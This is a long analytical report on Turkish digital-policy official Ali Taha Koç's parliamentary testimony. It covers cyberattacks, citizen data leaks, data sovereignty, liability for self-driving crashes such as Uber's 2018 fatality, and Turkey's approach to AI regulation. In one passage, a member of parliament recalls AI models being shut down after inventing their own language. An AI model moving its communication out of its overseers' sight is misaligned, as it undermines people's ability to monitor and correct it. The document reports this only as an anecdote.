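Koç's description of a typical attack was clear and mostly accurate. In his account, the attackers study an organisation's staff for up to six months, choose one of them, and send a message that persuades this person to enter their password. They then use the captured account to send a colleague harmful software hidden in what looks like a briefing note. They repeat this until they control an account with full privileges. The software lies dormant at first and later sends data out disguised as normal email traffic.

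He overstated the point when he added that nobody could get past a firewall and install software from outside without first taking over an account. A server flaw can let attackers in without help from the staff. Three weeks after that hearing, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw of this kind in widely used software.

Koç expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. The office used it to look for unusual behaviour, such as activity at night from an employee who should be asleep. In his chapter, he wrote that AI can model attacks and create new ones, and predicted that it would increasingly find weaknesses and respond to attacks automatically. In his view, only smarter methods could stop smart attacks, and Turkey should also aim to become a cyber power that deters others. In 2023 he told members that an AI attacker could be a tougher opponent than a human one, so AI should act as a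 white hat, looking for weaknesses in order to fix them.

In the same hearing, Altıntaş asked about attacks on the e-Government Gateway. Koç replied that people confused hacking a user with hacking a system. If you give a burglar the key to your house, he said, the break-in is not evidence that the lock is faulty. The office had contacted people who publicly claimed that the Gateway had been hacked, and he suggested that they preferred that claim because it attracted more attention.

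The distinction is real, but the owner of a system also decides how much damage a stolen password can do. The Gateway offered a second check by text message, which would stop most people with a stolen password from getting in. The office had made it optional, and only 918,000 of 62 million users, or 1.5 per cent, had turned it on. One member, Semra Kaplan Kıvırcık, said that she used the Gateway constantly but had only just learned of the option from Koç. She had tried to activate it during the meeting and failed. Koç admitted that a password alone was not secure enough and promised to extend the second check to all users that year.

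His distinction also leaves out the largest leaks. In April 2016, the month the data protection law came into force, the identity numbers and addresses of nearly 50 million citizens appeared online. Officials said the data were old and probably came from an electoral roll. If they were right, someone with a copy of the roll could have leaked it without any citizen giving away a key or anyone breaking into the Gateway.

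In March 2021 attackers broke into a server of Yemeksepeti, a food delivery company, and took the data of about 21.5 million customers. The data protection authority fined the company 1.9 million lira, or about 0.09 lira per customer. In September 2024, after Koç had left the office, the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, acknowledged that citizens' data had leaked during the pandemic but said there was no current leak. Citizens could have done little to prevent any of these breaches by being more careful.

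At the first hearing, Altıntaş complained that everyone in Turkey asks for identity numbers, although people also use them to log in to the Gateway. Selman Özboyacı, a member for Konya, mentioned the trouble at Yemeksepeti and said that he had a legal problem involving his own number. Koç answered that an identity number never changes, so a leak cannot be undone. He said the state should therefore stop relying on the number as proof of identity and add a text message, a fingerprint or an eye scan. Adding a text message is good advice, but a fingerprint has the same weakness as the number, because its owner cannot change it after a leak.

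### Keeping data in Turkey

Koç argued for digital sovereignty on grounds of both security and power. Erdoğan often says that the world is bigger than five, meaning the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In 2021 Koç adapted this to say that the world is bigger than GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). He argued that these companies knew more about people than many states did, and that Turkey could no more entrust its cybersecurity to foreign companies than its borders to foreign soldiers. He pointed to China as a model, since it had built its own equivalents of these companies.

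Bayır, the member for İzmir, told the committee in 2023 that someone had taken over his Twitter account, which had 57,000 followers, three months earlier. He had exchanged a message or two with the company but not got the account back. Koç replied that such platforms have their own constitutions, which can change with the owner, and that "digital freedom" required domestic products.

Koç acknowledged that this would be hard. Türk Telekom's Yaay could not compete with Twitter because it had too few users, and civil servants resisted Pardus, a Turkish operating system, because they had learned to use Microsoft's at school.

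Altıntaş supported keeping critical data in Turkey but warned against doing it the way Russia had. He said LinkedIn did not work there, and young Turks needed it to make contacts abroad. Russia had blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to store Russians' data inside the country. Koç answered only that Google no longer worked there either. Google's search engine was still available in Russia, though the company had stopped selling advertising there.

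Koç did not want to isolate Turkey either. He was about to take the country into the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, although the EU had excluded it from the cybersecurity part because it was not a full member.

At Turkcell, Koç has had to turn these views into investments. The company has large data centres in Turkey, including one in Gebze, near Istanbul. In the 2021 interview he proudly described a video call between Erdoğan and 160 ambassadors that ran on a domestic operator's software from a data centre in Gebze. In 2026 he still pursues national data independence, but partly through Google Cloud, the computing business of one of the five companies he used to warn about. In November 2025 Turkcell and Google announced a partnership under which Google is to open a cloud region in Turkey, meaning a group of data centres that serves customers from inside the country. Google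 plans to invest $2 billion and Turkcell $1 billion.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in January 2023 Koç already wanted Google to come to Turkey. It also satisfies his motto that Turkey's data will stay in Turkey, at least for customers who choose to store their data there. But the software is still Google's, and American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even on servers abroad. Customers can reduce that risk by encrypting their data and keeping the keys themselves.

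## Liability, regulation and international rules

At both hearings Koç introduced the legal side of AI with videos of cars making mistakes, then asked who was to blame. He often got the causes wrong, which matters because anyone assigning blame has to start with the cause.

### What went wrong with the cars

Koç's simplest example, from 2021, was a 35 speed sign that a car's camera read as 85 when the 3 was made slightly bigger, though any person would still read it as 35. The American security company McAfee had published a similar experiment in February 2020. Its researchers lengthened the middle bar of the 3 with a short strip of black tape, and a 2016 Tesla on cruise control began accelerating towards 85 miles per hour. Koç concluded that AI was still very easy to fool. That was true of the camera McAfee tested, although a newer model from the same supplier passed the test.

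The sign, like the horse-drawn cart, is evidence against his claim that AI locks up when it meets something unfamiliar, because the camera gave a wrong number and the car acted on it. TBMM recorded a similar example from 2023, when a car following a lorry loaded with traffic lights registered the lights as coming towards it.

Koç nevertheless used the freezing theory to explain why a car had hit an overturned vehicle across two lanes. He said nobody had taught the software that one vehicle could fill two lanes, so it got a "blue screen" and did not brake. He said the crash happened in China, but the video was probably the well-known one from Taiwan, where a Tesla drove into an overturned lorry in June 2020. The driver told police he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had braked too late.

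An unfamiliar shape may have played a part, but driver-assistance systems of that generation often failed to brake for stationary objects of any kind, and Tesla's manual warned owners about this. Deniz Yavuzyılmaz, a member for Zonguldak, said the car in the video had not slowed down for a person on the road either, and Koç agreed. The training data for driving software includes people, so Koç's explanation cannot be complete.

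The fatal crash is the best documented of his cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Koç told members that the lighting left only half of the bicycle visible. He said the software expected people to be between 1.5 and 2 metres tall and so did not recognise a person.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a different account in 2019. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. They had also built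 in a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car's original Volvo braking system was off during the test.

More data might have helped with the labels, but it would not have removed the pause or switched Volvo's system back on. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators, and Arizona's weak oversight. Koç mentioned the phone but none of Uber's decisions, which matter most for judging liability.

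In 2023 he added the example of a driver who slept while police chased the car for about fifteen minutes. He said this had happened recently in America, but the details closely match a case near Bamberg, Germany, two weeks before the hearing. When the chair asked whether the car was driverless, Koç said yes. The car in Bamberg was a Tesla with driver assistance, which requires the driver to stay alert, and the police opened a case against the driver.

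Only Uber's car was a test of driverless technology. In the others, the person at the wheel was still supposed to be driving, so responsibility is much clearer than Koç suggested.

Koç hoped that Togg, Turkey's own electric car, would avoid these problems because it constantly exchanges signals with its surroundings. But a woman pushing a bicycle sends no signals, and an overturned lorry may not send any either.

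### Who is responsible, and under whose law

In 2021, according to TBMM, Koç asked whether the guilty party was the engineer, the algorithm, the company that collected the data and labelled it badly, or the user. In 2023 he asked whether they should share the blame, and in what proportions. He also asked which country's law would apply if a company developed a system in one country and sold it in another. He said that neither Turkey, the OECD nor the UN knew the answers. In the case of the speed sign, whoever altered the sign is also an obvious suspect, but his list omits them.

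For cars, he was too pessimistic. Turkish law already covered most of this, although its authors were not thinking of AI:

- The keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries it causes, even without being personally at fault, and must have insurance. The victim does not need to find out who wrote the software.
- Since March 2021, manufacturers and importers have also been liable for damage caused by unsafe products.
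- If several parties are liable, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and they divide it among themselves afterwards.
- Courts can impose criminal penalties only on people, so neither an algorithm nor a company can go to prison or receive a criminal fine.
- Someone injured by a foreign product can generally choose between the law of the manufacturer's country and that of the country where the buyer acquired it.

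Outside traffic, there is often no automatic liability or compulsory insurance. A victim who sues a manufacturer has to prove that the product was defective, which is hard when the evidence is inside the company's software. If the Turkish Brain Project's software missed a brain bleed, for instance, the patient might try to sue the doctor, the hospital or the developers, who included Koç's own office. Koç insisted that the doctor always decides, which suggests he would have held the doctor responsible, but he did not say so.

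American law also resolved the Uber case. The company settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. This outcome may not have been fair, given what the NTSB had found out about the company.

Koç's successor, Yusuf Tancan, still presented the question as open. According to TBMM's *Meclis Araştırması Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), in February 2025 he showed the parliamentary inquiry into AI a video of the same crash. Ednan Arslan, a member for İzmir, asked who should be penalised, and Tancan replied that this was one of the questions ahead of them. Tancan also asked whether anyone had checked the car's safety beforehand and what responsibility the inspectors bore.

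In 2021 Abdullah Koç, the member of parliament for Ağrı, asked whether law faculties would open departments on liability for AI. Ali Taha Koç mentioned a project with Bilkent University and said about 20 law students had interned at his office that year. He said people had asked what lawyers were doing there, but the office needed lawyers who understood AI.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

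Koç proposed an international norm for AI like the one for nuclear energy. He did not explain which nuclear rules he meant, but the comparison is useful for liability. Turkey belongs to the Paris Convention of 1960, which settles both of his questions for nuclear accidents. The plant's operator alone is liable, even without fault, so victims do not have to trace the accident to a designer or a pump supplier. The operator must also have insurance or other financial cover. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims.

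A nuclear plant has one licensed operator and a fixed address, but it is much less clear who operates a car that partly drives itself. If the owner is the operator, a nuclear-style rule would shield the manufacturer from claims, which the Uber crash does not seem to justify. If the manufacturer is the operator, the rule makes more sense for cars, but it would not work for a free AI model that thousands of people have downloaded and modified.

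Koç may have been thinking of safety inspections instead, but that comparison is even weaker. Inspectors can count reactors and weigh uranium, while anyone with a copy of a program can make another. Even nuclear liability rules are not universal, since China, which has one of the largest reactor fleets, has not joined the main treaties.

Existing international rules for vehicles would have been a more modest model than the nuclear power rules Koç looked to. In June 2020 a UN forum adopted a regulation on systems that can keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Turkey is a party to the agreement behind it. The regulation requires the car to record when the system was driving, which is the kind of evidence a court would need. It does not specify who pays, so Koç was right that the UN had not settled liability.

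### Ethics, deepfakes and superintelligence

Koç told members in 2021 that AI was "an ethics and law issue" and not only a technological one, and that his office put people at the centre of all its projects. As an example, he described an elderly man who had told him, "I don't like you at all," because online services had replaced the trips to the hospital and the bank that gave him a chance to chat. Koç concluded that people needed a life offline too.

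The National AI Strategy's more formal list of principles covers proportionality, safety and security, fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability, data sovereignty and a say for many different groups. At the hearings Koç discussed safety, accountability and especially data sovereignty at length, but said almost nothing about fairness. None of his examples involved a system that treated one group worse than another. In 2025 Tancan did mention biased decisions in recruitment.

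Koç was calm about the largest risks. In 2023 he said that thinking devices were not the doomsday scenario of science fiction films and would make life more comfortable. Members were less sure. Mehmet Erdoğan, a member for Gaziantep, recalled a committee trip to France where an engineer told them about shutting down two AI models that had invented their own language.

Koç agreed that everything would change if AI became conscious. He did not expect this soon, because he thought that AI did only simple, repeatable jobs that could be modelled mathematically, and that consciousness could not be. This description of AI was already out of date, since ChatGPT had come out six weeks earlier. His reassurance also addressed the wrong danger, because software can kill someone without being conscious, as Uber's had.

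Koç's more specific warnings were more convincing. He said a hacker might take over a pacemaker connected to a phone and give its owner a heart attack. The concern was reasonable, because in 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration had announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers.

Koç's demonstration of deepfakes was mostly celebratory. After making Cahit Arf's portrait speak, he joked that his office could make a ten-lira note talk. Arf had discussed whether machines could think in a 1959 lecture in Erzurum. Koç suggested that Arf was the first to ask this, but the British mathematician Alan Turing had done so in 1950.

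Koç gave no warning about misuse. Four months later Muharrem İnce withdrew from the presidential election, three days before the vote, after sexual images circulated that he said were fake. By 2025 the office was warning about misuse. Şeyma Özcan, its head of international relations, told the inquiry that false news, propaganda and deepfakes were among the greatest risks of AI. She thought social media platforms themselves had to detect and label such content, because each new detection program soon became useless as the generators changed.

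Koç has addressed ethics again at Turkcell, telling RCR Wireless News in *Turkcell is actively investing in AI* that the company had established its own "Artificial Intelligence Principles". Company principles can be useful, but they do not give an injured customer a right to compensation.

*Turkcell Genel Müdürü Koç* (Türk, 2026) reported on 1 October that Koç told a panel on data centres in Şanlıurfa that people might one day call AI "superintelligence". He was commenting on the name rather than making a forecast, and he did not mention any new danger. At the same event he said that it was wrong to compare AI with people. This is hard to reconcile with his first remark, because superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in almost every field, which is a comparison with people. His own 2021 definition of AI, machines that can decide like a human, also relied on that comparison.

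### Guidelines first, law later

Turkey responded to these issues mainly with guidance. In 2021 the data protection authority published recommendations on personal data in AI. In 2024 the Higher Education Council published an ethics guide for using generative AI in research, and the ethics board for public officials issued its own rules. The Digital Transformation Office had also drafted a circular on trustworthy AI in the public sector, and in February 2025 Tancan said he expected it to become official soon.

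Members of parliament could propose laws themselves. A bill of June 2024 borrowed heavily from the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places the strictest duties on the riskiest. The bill kept the figure for the Act's highest fine but changed the currency, from 35 million euros to 35 million lira, then about one million euros. Both texts also allowed a fine of 7 per cent of turnover instead, so a large company could still have faced a heavy fine. Parliament had not passed the bill when the office closed.

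The inquiry commission, which began work in January 2025 under Fatih Dönmez, was to recommend steps on the benefits, risks and legal basis of AI. Dönmez asked Tancan whether the government needed a law and how urgently. Tancan replied that the office and the industry ministry were working on alignment with the AI Act. Some officials wanted to start with regulations, which the government can issue more quickly than a law. The office accepted this as a first step but thought a law should follow without delay.

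Yunus Emre, a member for Istanbul, wanted the commission to consider democracy and human rights as well as the economy, and Dönmez said that it would. But trade was the most pressing reason for aligning with EU rules. The EU is Turkey's main trading partner, and its AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU. A Turkish company exporting diagnostic software to Germany has to comply whatever the Turkish parliament decides. Turkish legislation could make this easier by creating domestic bodies to test and certify the software. It would also be needed to give people in Turkey the same protection as the company's German customers.

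However, copying the AI Act would not have answered Koç's question. The act mostly sets out what companies must do before and after they put a system on the market, not who compensates a victim, and it leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation. The EU's new product liability directive is closer to what he was asking about. It treats software as a product and makes it easier for victims to obtain evidence from manufacturers. EU countries have to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

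In Turkey, the Cybersecurity Presidency took over the legislative work on public-sector AI after the office closed.

### Turkey in international bodies

Koç said in 2023 that his office was very active in work on AI rules at the EU and the OECD. The table separates what Turkey joined while he was in office from what came after he left for Turkcell in autumn 2023. The entries on the Global Partnership on AI, the UN and the Council of Europe draw on TBMM.

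| Agreement or body | Turkey's part | Under Koç? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Adopted them as a member | Yes |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | Adopted it with the other members | Yes |
| Global Partnership on AI | Applied in 2020, full member from 2022 | Yes |
| EU's Digital Europe Programme | Signed towards the end of 2023 | Preparation only |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | No |
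| UN resolutions on AI proposed by the US and China, 2024 | Co-sponsored both | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Negotiated, but had not signed by February 2025 | First part of the talks |

Most of these texts are not legally binding. But the Global Partnership, a group of governments that supports research on responsible AI, gave Turkey the lead on a project about how public bodies can provide data for AI.

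In January 2023, Koç expected to sign up within the month to the Digital Europe Programme, which offered funding. His office had already been preparing eight universities to become European Digital Innovation Hubs, which can receive substantial EU funding. Turkey could take part in the programme's projects on AI and high-performance computing, but not in those on cybersecurity. Koç told members that this exclusion did not matter because Turkey would carry on with its own cybersecurity projects. It still mattered a little, since he had told the 2021 committee that cooperation was very important because attacks spread from one institution to another.

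The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, came closest to producing the binding norm that Koç wanted. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Digital Transformation Office negotiated for Turkey and held a seat on the bureau of the responsible committee.

Özcan told the inquiry that negotiators in those talks spent four rounds, about a year, on whether the convention should cover private companies in the same way as public bodies. Turkey and the EU wanted the same principles for both, while the United States, Canada, Britain, Israel and Japan wanted to treat them separately. Özcan found this hard to understand, since a discriminatory system does the same harm whoever runs it. The American delegates explained that risk assessments for companies in their country were voluntary.

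The compromise lets each country choose how to deal with the private sector and change its choice later. Countries that join must address the risks from private companies, but they do not have to apply the convention's own principles and obligations to those companies. Özcan called this part "definitely not binding", which is a slight overstatement.

Tancan said that Turkey would sign soon and that the office was preparing for this with the Foreign Ministry. Emre was less impressed by the list of Turkey's partnerships with individual countries. He pointed out that the entry for the United States was a visitor programme that takes thousands of people on tours of America every year. Özcan agreed. She said that such partnerships were still rare everywhere because countries first had to agree on what they meant by words like transparency. Even international organisations differed. NATO's principles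 for AI leave out transparency, an omission she thought natural for a military alliance.
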